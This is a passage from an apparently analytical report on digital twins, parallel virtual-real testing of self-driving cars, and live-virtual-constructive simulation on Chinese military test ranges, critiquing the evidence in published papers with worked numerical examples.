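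A model of an enemy aircraft fails the definition more clearly if the aircraft sends it no data. Analysts may know a lot about the aircraft type from photographs, radar recordings and wreckage, but these describe the type or other aircraft of that type, not the one that will appear tomorrow. Feeding a live radar track into the model helps a little because the model then follows an individual aircraft. But the measurements cover only position and movement, the pilot may be trying to mislead the radar, and nobody can use the model's results to change the aircraft. Such a model is a simulation, or an artificial system if it runs beside a real operation. An operational test is supposed to include opposition, so a digital twin cannot cover about half of what the test needs.

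China's new space telescope falls between these. Li (2026) reports in *Digital twin used to test space telescope* (China Daily) that scientists spent six years on a simulation of the Chinese Space Station Survey Telescope, which has a 2-meter aperture. The simulation produces images that imitate, pixel by pixel, what the telescope will see, so that researchers can solve problems on the ground. Li calls it a digital twin, and the name fits to the extent that the scientists feed it measurements of the actual mirror and detectors. But the telescope has not yet launched, so they have no data from orbit to correct the simulation's predictions of how it will behave there.

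Engineers can only estimate how a brake behaves, but they can copy software exactly into a digital twin, which matters for weapons that learn. A copy of a drone's image recognizer will make the same mistakes as the original when it receives the same picture. The copy stays accurate until somebody retrains the drone's recognizer without updating the twin.

### What defense researchers have built and what they have drawn

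*Digital Application of Equipment System Test and Evaluation Based on Digital Twin* (Dang, Yu and Yang, 2024) deals most directly with test and evaluation. Dang, Yu and Yang, of the Beijing Institute of Tracking and Telecommunications Technology, say that trials of real equipment are increasingly inadequate for complex equipment. They compare digital twins with parallel experiment (running an equipment trial alongside a simulation of the same trial), combine the two, and discuss how, when and where test staff should use the combination.

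Dang and colleagues use a satellite as their example, which suits the purpose because a satellite can't return to the test range after launch but keeps sending telemetry. They design an architecture for the tests and a plan for applying it. They also have a library of digital models, and they report that two typical test scenarios confirmed the models' reliability. They want the results to support planning for later missions in orbit and evaluation of the satellite's performance.

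The architecture and the plan are designs, so the paper is essentially a simulation demonstration. Two scenarios can validate the models only under the conditions they cover, and the reliability of that validation depends on the real measurements used.

An earlier paper on another satellite, *Multi-granularity Comparision and Modification of BeiDou Satellite Digital Twin Model* (Lei, Li and Dong, 2022), compares a model of BeiDou M5, a satellite in China's navigation system, with real telemetry from orbit. It divides the model into levels of detail and starts with the coarsest, correcting the model at each level before moving to a finer one. A wrong figure for the satellite's total power use alerts engineers to an error, but a correct total can still hide component errors that cancel out, which only the finer comparison would reveal. Lei and colleagues describe the results as fairly good.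 Data from a satellite in operation is better evidence than any scenario that exists only in software, but the comparison tests how well the model matches the satellite, not whether the satellite is fit for service.

*Research on digital twin driven intelligent weaponry support technology* (Fang, Nie and colleagues, 2023) examines supportability, which means how easily a unit can keep equipment working with the people, spares and tools it has. Its architecture applies twins to designing equipment for easy support, test and evaluation, virtual training, maintenance, and planning support tasks. In test and evaluation, for instance, Zhou's assessors already record how long a crew takes to get a vehicle off a flatcar, and a twin could use each new time to improve its forecast of the next move.

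Fang and colleagues present their proposed supportability test only as a diagram. They built a demonstration system for storing and maintaining equipment, and offer it as evidence that twins are feasible for specific support tasks. It is fair evidence for storage, but storage is an easier case because the equipment stays put and changes slowly, and no one is attacking the sensors. A supportability test would need data on failures during hard use, which is more difficult to collect. The group's next paper, *Research on Construction and Application of Weaponry Digital Twin* (Hong, Fang and colleagues, 2024), from the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, also deals with maintenance. For it, the group built a twin that represents an item's shape, its physical workings and its behavior on a mission.

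*Digital twin battlefield* (Xiong and Li, 2025) proposes a four-layer architecture for a twin of the whole battlefield. Xiong and Li argue that current combat simulations interpret the situation too late and can't update their physical models. They also discuss where commanders might use the twin and which technologies it needs, such as data collection and updating models during combat. The most useful part of this concept paper is its comparison of the proposed twin with wargame models and with mission-state diagrams, which trace how a task moves from one state to the next.

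| | Digital twin battlefield | Wargame model | Mission-state diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Command and combat units of all types, and the environment | The same | Combat units of all types |
| Virtual counterpart | Offline model from historical data, which live data can correct | Offline model from historical data | None |
| Data | Collected in real time throughout | Entered all at once before the run | None |
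| How it projects events | From the goal and the current situation, while events unfold | From goals set at the start | By following the steps and states of a task |

Without the live data, the first column is the same as the second. A digital twin battlefield is therefore a wargame with a data feed that works during combat, and nobody in the paper has built that feed. It would include position and fuel reports from a commander's own tanks but none from the enemy's, so half of the twin would consist of estimates like the one for the enemy aircraft.

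*Combat Simulation Platform Based on Reconfigurable Digital Twin* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, Beijing Institute of Technology, 2026) takes up the same idea and goes a step beyond an architecture by describing a simulation platform. A platform that runs in a laboratory still has the same problem with data about the enemy.

### Objects and conditions that supply no data

Repeated tests can make a digital twin's estimates much more precise without adding any information about the conditions that matter. If engineers repeat a braking test ten times on dry asphalt, and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of their estimate of deceleration falls from 0.5 to 0.09 m/s², but the tests provide no information about braking on mud. The smaller figure is correct for dry asphalt, but a careless reader may apply it to the vehicle's braking in general.

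Some of the proposals would use twins for more than this allows. In their table of twin technologies, Fang and colleagues describe simulation as a way to project events for "unknown tasks and unknown scenes". A model can produce a result for a scene its builders never measured, and that result may be good enough for braking at a speed between two tested ones. But data from past operation will include a case like the truck on the wet road only by chance.

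Digital twins also have trouble modeling people. *Construction of Digital Twin Battlefield with Command and Control as the Core*, a 2023 conference paper, concedes that a twin battlefield can't fully map the real combat process and that its models of command are relatively weak. Sensors can record what a commander ordered, but not what the commander would have ordered if the left flank had collapsed, and a simulated battle quickly reaches situations like that.

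A twin can also stop receiving data from its vehicle. In *Research on Digital Twin System Platform Framework and Key Technologies*, a paper on unmanned ground equipment, Wang, Zhang and colleagues say that the dynamic and uncertain nature of the battlefield poses new problems for twins. When a vehicle loses its radio link, its twin continues predicting from the last good measurement. Engineers can make the twin's stated uncertainty grow with time, so that after some months without data its margin of error for braking is wider than 0.26 m/s². This accounts for wear, because engineers know roughly how fast brake pads wear, but not for sudden damage. If a fragment cuts a brake line, the twin will still show a healthy vehicle until someone inspects it.

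## Parallel testing of self-driving vehicles

Researchers developed parallel testing under the easier conditions of civilian test tracks, where a car rarely loses contact with its digital twin and engineers can walk over and inspect it when it does.

Testers of self-driving cars, like testers of weapons, link a virtual proving ground to a real one because neither is enough alone. According to *Survey of testing techniques of autonomous driving software* (2021), a Chinese review, simulation can't fully reproduce real driving, and real tests are usually too few to cover the situations a car may meet.

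### Describing driving as tasks and functions

Testers need a description of driving that works in both proving grounds before they can link the two. *Intelligence testing for autonomous vehicles* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2016) starts from two existing kinds of test. In scenario-based testing, engineers put the car in a traffic situation and see whether it gets through. In functionality-based testing, they check abilities one at a time, such as recognizing a red light or keeping to a lane.

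Scenario tests and function tests both have weaknesses. If a car hits a pedestrian in a scenario test, engineers can't tell from the collision alone whether the car failed to see the person, to predict where they would walk, or to brake. A car that passes every function test may still fail when it has to use several functions at once. Li and his colleagues combine the two methods in a "semantic diagram", which connects driving situations to the tasks they contain and the functions each task needs.

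Take an unprotected left turn, in which no green arrow holds back the oncoming traffic, with a pedestrian on the road the car is turning into. Testers could break it down like this:

| Part of the turn | Functions the car needs |
|---|---|
| Choose a gap in the oncoming traffic | Detect the oncoming car, estimate its speed, decide whether to go |
| Cross the oncoming lane | Steer along the curve, keep track of the oncoming car |
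| Pass the pedestrian crossing | Detect the pedestrian, predict their path, stop and pull away |

Li and his colleagues report that in their experiments this approach gave a quantitative measure of a car's intelligence. Any such score depends on which tasks the testers include and how they weight them, so two laboratories could rank the same cars differently. The article appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Vehicles* before Fei-Yue Wang, one of its authors, became the journal's editor, and it isn't one of the five retracted papers described earlier.

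Researchers outside Wang's circle have taken up the idea. Tang, Bruto da Costa and colleagues (2024), a British group, object to pass/fail scoring because it makes root causes hard to find and gives no statistical guarantee that the testing is sufficient. They see promise in splitting driving into tasks and "function atoms", but found that none of the leading scenario description languages supported this approach.

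The breakdown is less helpful with end-to-end software, in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into steering and braking. Engineers have no separate pedestrian detector to examine. They can remove the pedestrian from the test and see whether the failure disappears, but that tells them which situation is too hard for the car, not how to fix the software. *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles Part I* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), a survey that Li Li and Wang co-wrote, similarly says that the safety of learned control in general is very hard to validate because nobody can explain its failures.

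### One task through the loop

Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Parallel testing of vehicle intelligence via virtual-real interaction*, presented the method to an international audience in *Science Robotics*. The 15 authors, including Fei-Yue Wang, come from Tsinghua University, the Institute of Automation, Xi'an Jiaotong University and elsewhere. They describe a "self-driven closed-loop" system, in which the results of one test help determine the next. It gives cars more challenging tests to speed up their evaluation and development.

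If testers combine the task breakdown with Wang's ACP loop, they get a cycle of four steps:

1. Describe a task, including the place, the participants and the functions it needs, and set a range for each quantity that can vary.
2. Draw values from those ranges, run the car's software in the virtual ground, and score each run.
3. Send a few of those runs to the real track, choosing ones where the software nearly fails or where the simulation is least trustworthy.
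4. Compare the track results with the virtual ones, correct the virtual ground, and look for harder versions of the task.

Suppose that in the left turn the car reaches the pedestrian crossing 3 s after it starts to turn, and its rear leaves the oncoming lane at 4 s. The software starts the turn whenever the oncoming car is at least 6 s away. With nobody on the crossing, the car always clears the lane at least 2 s before the oncoming car arrives, so it passes every test of gap selection.

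Now a pedestrian steps onto the crossing and needs 3 s to get out of the car's path. If the pedestrian steps out 1 s into the turn, the path is clear at 4 s. The car arrived at 3 s, so it has to wait for 1 s with its rear in the oncoming lane. More generally, a pedestrian who steps out $p$ seconds into the turn, for any $p$ up to 3, delays the car by $p$ seconds. If the oncoming car arrives after $g$ seconds without slowing down, the margin in seconds is

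$$m = g - 4 - p.$$

The testers run nine combinations in the virtual ground and count any margin below 1.5 s as hazardous. Three combinations are hazardous, and the one with $g = 6$ and $p = 2$ has a margin of zero. Each function works as its designers intended, since the car chooses an acceptable gap and stops for the pedestrian, but doing both in the same turn creates the danger.

For the track test, the testers choose $g = 6$ and $p = 1$, which has a predicted margin of 1 s. They use a mannequin for the pedestrian and a remote-controlled car with a foam body for the oncoming traffic. The real car gets clear with only 0.2 s to spare, because after stopping it hesitates for 0.8 s before it pulls away. The testers add this hesitation to every virtual run in which the car has to wait. The table gives the margin in seconds before and after the correction.

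| Oncoming car arrives after | Pedestrian steps out at 0 s | Pedestrian steps out at 1 s | Pedestrian steps out at 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 2.0 → 2.0 | 1.0 → 0.2 | 0.0 → −0.8 |
| 7 s | 3.0 → 3.0 | 2.0 → 1.2 | 1.0 → 0.2 |
| 8 s | 4.0 → 4.0 | 3.0 → 2.2 | 2.0 → 1.2 |

Five combinations are now hazardous, and one of them has a gap of 8 s. The next virtual runs should therefore include gaps of 9 and 10 s and pedestrians who step out later. The testers should also check the correction, because they have assumed from a single run that the car always hesitates for 0.8 s. They could run $g = 8$ and $p = 2$ on the track to see whether the margin is close to 1.2 s.

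The track test revealed the hesitation because the car was real, but it couldn't have revealed unexpected behavior by the pedestrian, because the mannequin moved exactly as programmed. A person who drops a phone halfway across the road and turns back for it won't appear in either proving ground unless a tester thinks of it. Linking the two grounds can therefore uncover unspecified behavior only in the parts that are real.

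Choosing the hardest tasks also limits the statistical conclusions a test can support. In *A Theoretical Foundation of Intelligence Testing and Its Application for Intelligent Vehicles*, Li, Zheng and Wang use a framework from learning theory to relate the number of sampled scenarios to the efficiency of testing. Guarantees of this type, like the missile calculation, normally require the test cases to come from the same mix as the cases in real use. The nine combinations above don't, so the fact that five are hazardous can't be used to estimate how often the car will be in danger on the road.

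*Behavioral Intention Prediction in Driving Scenes* (2022), a survey of methods for predicting what other road users will do, uses "parallel testing" to mean combining real and synthetic data rather than this loop. Real scenes make the synthetic ones more consistent and synthetic scenes add variety, which can be useful even without a proving ground.

### The Intelligent Vehicle Future Challenge

Researchers developed many of their test methods through the Intelligent Vehicle Future Challenge, a competition for self-driving cars. According to the slides for Wang's keynote speech *AI and Intelligent Vehicles Future Challenge (IVFC) in China*, six teams took part in the first challenge, in Xi'an in 2009. It served to check the results of a national research program on how computers process sights and sounds, which had 190 million yuan in funding from 2008 to 2017. By 2010 the organizers were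 using selected test scenarios inside a proving ground.

In *China's 12-Year Quest of Autonomous Vehicular Intelligence* (2021), the organizers review the competitions of 2009 to 2020. They write that they gradually developed theories, methods and tools for collecting test data and evaluating cars efficiently, and learned how to improve both the testing system and the cars. Xinhua (2025) reported that a team from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) won the 15th competition, which ended in Changshu on 14 December. The organizers designed it to test level 4 driving, in which a car needs no human driver within a defined area, and its themes included unexpected situations in open environments.

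Twelve years of competitions are good evidence that the organizers can run demanding tests on real cars, but not for the 2019 paper's main claim that parallel testing speeds up evaluation and development. All the teams in a competition take the same tests, so no group developed its car without them. Researchers could measure the gain by giving two teams of testers the same software with known faults, letting one use the linked grounds and the other only the track, and counting the faults each team finds in a week.

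*Research progress in testing and evaluation technologies for autonomous driving* (Zhao, 2023), a review by a large team in China, judged that existing tools did not meet the needs of cars at level 3 and above, which drive themselves under at least some conditions. It rated the development and use of simulation and digital twins as low, and recommended building an online system for accelerated testing in which the virtual and the real interact. Li and his colleagues had presented something very similar four years earlier, so the method had evidently not become standard by 2023.

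### Training in the test ground

Xiao Wang, a co-author of the 2019 paper who is now at Anhui University, wants to use parallel testing to train cars too. In *An Intelligent Architecture for Cognitive Autonomous Driving Based on Parallel Testing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that today's cars mostly assist a driver and only react to what they perceive, while a human driver explores and acts with a purpose. They want cars to go beyond perception learned from data and use knowledge to understand and reason. In the left turn, for example, a present-day car might brake when it detects somebody on the crossing, while a "cognitive" car might notice a bus at the stop and expect a passenger to walk out from behind it.

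Xiao Wang and colleagues, in an article in *Acta Automatica Sinica*, first review how self-driving technology developed and how testing helps to evaluate it. They then propose a way to build a space where engineers can train, test and evaluate a car's cognitive abilities, along with a framework for the training. The proposal is still a concept, but they expect it to provide a feasible route from perception to understanding.

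Using one space for both training and testing lets developers train the car on every failure, but it weakens the test. If they train the car on the five hazardous combinations until it passes them, the results show only that it has learned those five. To find out whether it has learned to turn left safely, testers need combinations the car has never encountered, preferably from a different source, since new tasks from the same generator may closely resemble the old ones.

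### VP-AutoTest

*VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025), from Tongji University in Shanghai with a co-author from Jilin University, gives the fullest recent account of a working platform. The platform links a test field with parking lots, straight roads, intersections and roundabouts to a virtual copy built from a high-definition map. The paper uses the term "virtual-physical fusion" rather than "parallel testing", but the arrangement is similar. A year earlier, the trade publication Gasgoo reported on a closed test system at the university, intended for continuous city driving, in *Tongji University launches world's first unmanned cloud-controlled autonomous vehicle testing system* (2024).

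The tests can include more than ten types of participant. The physical ones include 14 self-driving cars, mannequins, and driverless target vehicles with soft foam bodies that cars can hit. The virtual ones include simulated traffic, cars that people steer from driving simulators, and a self-driving car's computer running without the car. Ordinary cars without special equipment can also take part. Roadside sensors track them and reproduce them in the virtual field, and Cui and colleagues report that the copy stays within 10 cm of the real car. The roadside units have a delay of up to 200 ms, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 m. The copy can stay within 10 cm at that speed only if the delay is usually far shorter or the software predicts the car's movement.

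In adversarial testing, an algorithm drives some of the surrounding cars and makes them more aggressive when the test car copes well. In one case, the test car was turning left and didn't slow down to yield when a car going straight sped up from 9 to 12 km/h to get through first. In another, the test car merged without leaving enough room for an accelerating car, and the two collided side to side.

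Cui and colleagues measured danger by time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their speed. For example, a 20 m gap closing at 10 m/s gives 2 s. They counted values below 2.5 s as hazardous events, and adversarial testing raised the frequency of these events from 2.64% to 5.80%, about 2.2 times as high. They don't report the number of runs or how much the rate varies between them. A good adversary must also leave the tested car a way to avoid a crash, because testers learn little from an unavoidable one. The car that sped up to 12 km/h met this requirement.

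Another kind of test, "parallel deduction", checks whether safety drivers take over too early. According to statistics cited by Cui and colleagues, drivers start 77% of takeovers on their own initiative, without a system failure. When a driver takes over, the platform copies the scene into the traffic simulator and lets the car's software continue there. In one case at a T-junction, a safety driver braked during an unprotected left turn and let an oncoming car pass at 19 km/h. In the simulation, the software went first and the oncoming car slowed down to let it through, so Cui and colleagues treat the takeover as inappropriate.

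That conclusion depends on the simulated driver yielding. The real oncoming driver might also have yielded, or might have sped up like the car in the adversarial test, in which case the safety driver was right. A fairer test would run the scene many times with simulated drivers of different temperaments and measure how often the software gets through safely.

The paper's strongest result comes from a cooperation test in which three physical and three virtual cars crossed an intersection together. All of them got through, but after about 4 s one car suddenly stopped in the middle. The team compared the run with the simulation and found that another car had braked more gently than its simulated version, because comfort matters more in real cars. This triggered the first car's emergency response. The cooperation method had performed well in simulation, and Cui and colleagues conclude that it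 needs refinement before use on real vehicles. This is the same kind of finding as the hesitation in the left turn, except that the stop actually happened.

### How closely the platform matches the road

To check the platform, the team ran five kinds of scenario with real cars, using human drivers for the surrounding traffic, and then rebuilt them on the platform. They compared the recorded movements in three stages. First they stretched or compressed the time axis to line the recordings up. Then they combined the many measured quantities into a few summary ones, and finally they calculated five measures of agreement. Three of the five are enough to show the pattern:

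| Scenario | Correlation (1 is best) | Root mean square error (lower is better) | Cross-fuzzy entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 0.993 | 0.247 | 0.143 |
| Changing lanes | 0.985 | 0.393 | 0.269 |
| Unprotected left turn | 0.989 | 0.378 | 0.065 |
| Roundabout | 0.985 | 0.431 | 0.056 |
| Intersection without signals | 0.990 | 0.445 | 0.036 |

Correlation measures whether two recordings rise and fall together, root mean square error measures the typical distance between them, and cross-fuzzy entropy measures how far their patterns differ. Cui and colleagues conclude that the platform is highly credible and that the differences are acceptable, though they set no limit in advance. They acknowledge that movements oscillate more on the platform than in reality, which they attribute to system delays and simplified models of the surrounding cars. Lining up the recordings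 in time is reasonable because two human drivers never start at exactly the same moment, but it can also remove some of the effect of those delays from the score.

The measures also give conflicting results. The intersection without signals has the largest error of the five scenarios but the best entropy. Cui and colleagues take the low entropy as a sign that the platform reproduces complicated interactions accurately. The conflict matters because they want the platform to use these scores to decide how much of a test should be physical. It adds physical participants where credibility is low, and virtual ones where credibility is high to save effort. The large error is a reason to use more real cars at the intersection, while the low entropy suggests that testers can safely use fewer. The paper gives no rule for combining the five measures into one.

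The platform is still a substantial hardware demonstration, and it has supported the first real-world round of OnSite, a competition for driving algorithms. Cui and colleagues plan to cover more scenarios, align the tests with developing regulations to support safety certification, and adapt the platform to end-to-end software. They also want to feed the failures the platform finds back into training, which would require a separate set of test tasks, as Xiao Wang's proposal does.

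### Drawing virtual cars into real sensor data

On VP-AutoTest, the tested car receives the positions of virtual vehicles as data. This tests the car's decisions but not its ability to recognize a vehicle in a camera image. An augmented-reality proving ground is meant to test both. In *An Augmented Reality-Based Proving Ground Vehicle-in-the-Loop Test Platform*, Liu, Xiang and colleagues (2024) drive a real car on an empty track and add virtual objects to what its sensors pick up. Lead author Liu Weiguo works at China's National Innovation Center of Intelligent and Connected Vehicles.

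For the camera, a computer in the trunk uses the real car's current position to calculate where a virtual car would appear, draws it into the image, and sends the result to the driving computer. For the lidar, which produces a cloud of points, the software finds free space in the real cloud, inserts the points that a virtual car would produce, and deletes the real points it would hide. The driving computer then brakes or steers the real car, and its new position goes back to the simulation. For simpler tests, the engineers can skip the images and send the driving computer a list of objects with their positions and speeds.

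This arrangement keeps the real background noise and clutter, and the real brakes and tires. Testers can also stage a collision without damaging anything. The equipment needs two generators mounted behind the car, and the front passenger has a brake pedal, as in a driving instructor's car.

Liu Weiguo's team tested automatic emergency braking on a car approaching a stationary vehicle in its lane at 75 km/h. The camera system takes about 100 ms to add the virtual objects, in which time the car travels about 2.1 m. Unless the engineers compensate for the delay, the obstacle appears 2.1 m farther away than it is, and the car brakes that much too late. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car that would have stopped just short of a real obstacle would hit the virtual one at about 19 km/h. Uncompensated delay makes the test harder than reality, so a pass is more reliable than a narrow failure.

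Track conditions are a larger limitation. The team used augmented reality partly because simulations can't reproduce many effects of weather and temperature on sensors. But the test site requires smooth, dry concrete or asphalt with good grip, good visibility, temperatures between 0 and 45 °C, and wind too light to affect the test. To include a truck on a wet road, the engineers would have to wet the track, and the software would have to draw both the truck and its reflection.

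## Linking real equipment, simulators and computer-generated forces on test ranges

On the augmented-reality track, one computer in the car's trunk produces all the virtual traffic. A military trial may involve a real radar on a range, a pilot in a simulator in another city and a hundred simulated drones on a server elsewhere. Engineers use the term live-virtual-constructive, or LVC, for a test or exercise that links them.

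A live participant is a person using real equipment, such as a pilot in an aircraft. A virtual participant is a person using simulated equipment, such as a pilot in a simulator. A constructive participant is a computer model of both the equipment and its users. Xue and Pan (2024), in *Design and Implementation of a Joint Simulation Test Platform Based on LVC*, write that testers take part in constructive simulation only by supplying data and setting the points at which the simulated forces must make a decision.

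These names date from a time when people made the decisions, and they do not clearly cover real equipment that decides for itself. An autonomous drone on a test flight counts as live, although nobody is flying it. Running the same drone's computer on a bench with a simulated flight is a hardware-in-the-loop test (real components running against simulated surroundings), which fits none of the three categories well.

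Two Chinese reviews from 2023 compare LVC with digital twins. *Application of Virtual-Real Simulation in Military Field* (Mao, Gao and colleagues) also compares it with parallel systems, and proposes combining virtual and real in training, operational tests, equipment development and maintenance. *Development of Several Typical Virtual Reality Fusion Technologies* (Feng, Dong and colleagues) also compares it with cyber-physical systems and the metaverse.

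Unlike parallel testing, live-virtual-constructive (LVC) simulation doesn't require anyone to correct a model. If a real drone turns more slowly than the simulated drones flying with it, the participants can finish the exercise without changing the simulated drones. In a parallel experiment, engineers would use the difference to correct the simulation. LVC can supply the connections between real and simulated equipment for parallel testing, but test staff have to add the correction step themselves.

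### Joining the participants

All participants need to agree on where things are. A real aircraft gets its latitude, longitude and height from satellite navigation, while a simulator may use a flat map measured in meters. At a distance $d$ from the center of the map, the Earth's surface has dropped below the flat plane by about $d^2/2R$, where $R$ is the Earth's radius. That is 8 m at 10 km and 785 m at 100 km. If nobody converts the coordinates, a simulated missile skimming the sea 100 km away appears at a height of nearly 800 m, where a radar could detect it, although the curve of the Earth would hide a real one.

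Real equipment, simulators and computer-generated forces also need to share a clock and run at the same speed. A constructive simulation can run much faster than real time, and Xue and Pan's software has a mode for this. Once a real vehicle or a person in a simulator joins, the whole test has to run in real time. If a flight takes 20 minutes, the range can complete at most 72 runs a day on one set of equipment, so a linked test cannot cover the million combinations that made simulation attractive.

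Messages between the participants need a common format, which might list who is reporting, the time, the position and the velocity. Several Chinese teams use a publish-and-subscribe arrangement, in which each program sends its data under a topic and other programs sign up for the topics they need. Data Distribution Service (DDS), an international standard of this kind, also lets engineers set how reliably each message must be delivered. If a participant reports its position twenty times a second, losing one report does little harm, but a report that a missile has hit must get through.

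Two systems can exchange messages perfectly even though the same message means different things in each. One simulator may list a tank as destroyed when it can't move, and another only when it can't fire. *Interoperability Model and Application of Military Training System* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale of interoperability levels for linked training systems and discusses it using a drone reconnaissance mission.

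A real radar can't detect an aircraft that exists only on a server. Engineers can add the aircraft to the radar's output, just as VP-AutoTest sends a car the positions of virtual vehicles. But this bypasses the antenna and receiver, the parts an enemy would jam.

*An Integrated Training Implementation Method Based on Virtual-Real Combination* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2024) studies a harder method, in which a transmitter sends false echoes through the air into the radar. An echo from an aircraft 30 km away returns 200 microseconds after the radar sends its pulse. If the transmitter stands 1 km from the radar, the signal needs only 6.7 microseconds to travel there and back, so the transmitter must wait 193.3 microseconds before replying. An error of one microsecond shifts the aircraft's apparent position by 150 m. The transmitter must also shift the frequency to imitate the aircraft's speed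 and make the echo 16 times weaker each time the distance doubles.

When several radars are used, the false echoes must be consistent across them, or the software that combines their tracks may show several aircraft instead of one. Hu and colleagues, of PLA Unit 63893 in Luoyang, work out the theory for controlling the echoes, planning the flight path and combining the tracks. They also analyze how software agents could let simulated forces fight real ones. Their paper, which is about air-defense training, consists of theory with a worked application, so it is closer to a concept than a trial report.

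### What a delay does to the result

If an aircraft is approaching at 300 m/s and the message giving its position takes 0.1 s to arrive, the aircraft is by then 30 m closer than the message indicates. If a simulated warhead destroys anything within 10 m, that delay alone can determine whether the computer records a hit.

Engineers usually deal with this by dead reckoning, a name they took from navigation. The receiving computer takes the last reported position and velocity and calculates where the aircraft should be now. If the aircraft keeps its speed and direction, the prediction is exact. If it accelerates at a rate $a$ during the delay $t$, the remaining error is

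$$\tfrac{1}{2}at^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 30 \times 0.1^2 = 0.15 \text{ m}$$

for an acceleration of 30 m/s², about three times the acceleration of gravity. The error grows with the square of the delay, so prediction becomes much less useful on a slow link:

| Delay (s) | Error without prediction (m) | Error with prediction, at 30 m/s² (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 300 | 15 |
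| 2 | 600 | 60 |

The receiving computer needs the age of the message to make this calculation, so the clocks must match. If they differ by 20 milliseconds, the predicted position is wrong by 6 m, 40 times the error from the acceleration.

Dead reckoning can also reduce the number of messages. The sender runs the same prediction as the receiver and sends an update only when the prediction is wrong by more than a set limit, such as 1 m. During a 30 m/s² turn, the error reaches that limit after 0.26 s and grows to 1.9 m in the 0.1 s the update takes to arrive. Quoting the 1 m limit as the range's accuracy would therefore understate the error by almost half.

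Prediction doesn't help with sudden events, such as a launch or a jammer switching on. A radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second sends 100 in 0.1 s, so a jammer that has to respond to each pulse can't wait for messages from another city. Even with no delay in the equipment, a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fiber. Jamming and the last moments of missile guidance therefore need to happen at one site. Long-distance links are better suited to maneuver and command, where a delay of a fraction of a second changes little.

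Delay matters more in testing than in training. An error that a trainee doesn't notice may do no harm, but in a test the same error affects the result. Test ranges should therefore publish their delays and position errors, though the available accounts of Chinese systems rarely include them.

### What Chinese teams have built

Xue and Pan work for ASN UAV Test Jingbian, a drone-testing company in Shaanxi province. They want to move from testing single items under standard conditions to testing several together in conditions closer to combat. Their platform has three parts. A set of tools covers planning, running and analyzing a test. A common support system provides the network, message software, simulation models and databases. Programs called interconnection agents translate between the platform and equipment that uses other protocols. The equipment can include real reconnaissance, command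 and launch systems as well as simulators.

Xue and Pan combine fast Ethernet with reflective memory, which copies data that one computer writes into its memory to the other computers almost at once. This kind of fast local link suits interactions where even a short delay matters. They also say that their message software adjusts reliability and frequency during a test and uses much less of the network than standard DDS. They publish no measurements of delay, position error or network load.

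Xue and Pan also say that the simulation engine can handle from dozens to millions of entities. If a million participants each sent a 100-byte position report ten times a second, the network would need to carry 8 billion bits a second, eight times the capacity of an ordinary gigabit line. The claim may hold for models running inside one computer cluster, but it is little evidence of how the platform would perform in a test that links separate sites. Xue and Pan show the software running and explain how staff would use it, but they name no weapon tested on it. The platform is best classed as a simulation demonstration with a design for connecting real equipment.

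A "logical range" is a set of test ranges in different places that engineers connect by network and use as one. In *Design and Application of Logical Range Framework Based on Digital Twin* (2023), Chen Hao, Dang and colleagues from Xi'an criticize this existing approach because test staff can't reuse equipment that is short-lived or works only once, and can't monitor in real time the state of everything taking part.

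One approach gives each piece of equipment a digital twin. A program called a proxy connects the equipment to the rest of the system, collecting and forwarding data and interpreting commands. Every proxy has the same basic functions, so engineers can add a new radar by writing a new proxy without changing the main software. The data goes to one database at the range and another in the cloud, and from there to a three-dimensional scene that displays the state of the equipment.

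Chen Hao's team tried this with three ranges in different regions, using two simulated radars, one simulated positioning system, four cameras and two inertial units, which measure acceleration and rotation. The team reports that the display stayed synchronized with the equipment in real time and that staff could replay past tests. It concludes that the method makes tests more efficient and somewhat cheaper, but gives no figures for delay, time saved or cost.

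This is a reasonable demonstration of monitoring, but it does not show that participants at the three ranges could interact, which requires much shorter delays than a display does. The team also has only a plan for solving the reuse problem, which is to use artificial intelligence to learn how a piece of equipment behaves during tests so that its twin can replace it later. A target drone sends no more data once a missile has destroyed it, so the model that replaces it in the next trial is an ordinary simulation of that type of drone, improved by some good recordings.

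*Design and Implementation of Hardware-in-the-loop Simulation System Based on Virtual-real Combination* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of real components in a linked test. The team, mainly from Northwestern Polytechnical University, built a laboratory rig for swarms of fixed-wing drones. It represented 32 aircraft in four groups on simulated reconnaissance and strike missions. Five had real flight-control computers, radio links and planning computers, and the other 27 were entirely software.

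None of the 32 drones flew. For the five with real hardware, a program calculated the forces on the aircraft and sent the flight-control computer a simulated position, speed and attitude, which the computer used in place of its own navigation data. To synchronize the real and simulated drones, the team gave both the same flight model, had both send data every 30 milliseconds, and started both at the same moment on a shared clock. A drone flying at 30 m/s moves 0.9 m between two of these messages.

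Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rig is realistic, stable and fast enough for real-time tests, but they support this mainly with screenshots. They don't report how far the paths of the five drones run in hardware differed from those of software drones flying the same routes. They could have measured this by flying a mission twice, with the same drone run first in hardware and then in software.

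The mixture also leaves most of the swarm's communication untested, because only 10 of the 496 pairs among its 32 drones have a real radio at both ends. A shared clock and identical flight models remove some of the irregularities that make real swarms hard to test. The rig can help find errors in the planning software, but it can't show how the swarm would cope with poor radio contact. Zhang and colleagues leave connecting real airborne sensors for later work.

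Adding simulated drones is supposed to make large swarms affordable to test, but the rig's ground-monitoring software also limits it to 32 aircraft. Zhang and colleagues cite larger flights of 67, 119 and 200 real fixed-wing drones by China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company.

Liu, Yang and colleagues, from a research institute of the China State Shipbuilding Corporation and Beihang University, combine a real boat with a simulated environment in *Design of the Autonomous Navigation Test System for Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (2023). They write that sea trials are slow and expensive, but that pure simulation reproduces a boat's motion poorly. They therefore keep the boat's real drive system and motion, and simulate the scene around it and its sensor data. Software matches the position and attitude of the boat's digital twin to those of the real boat in real time.

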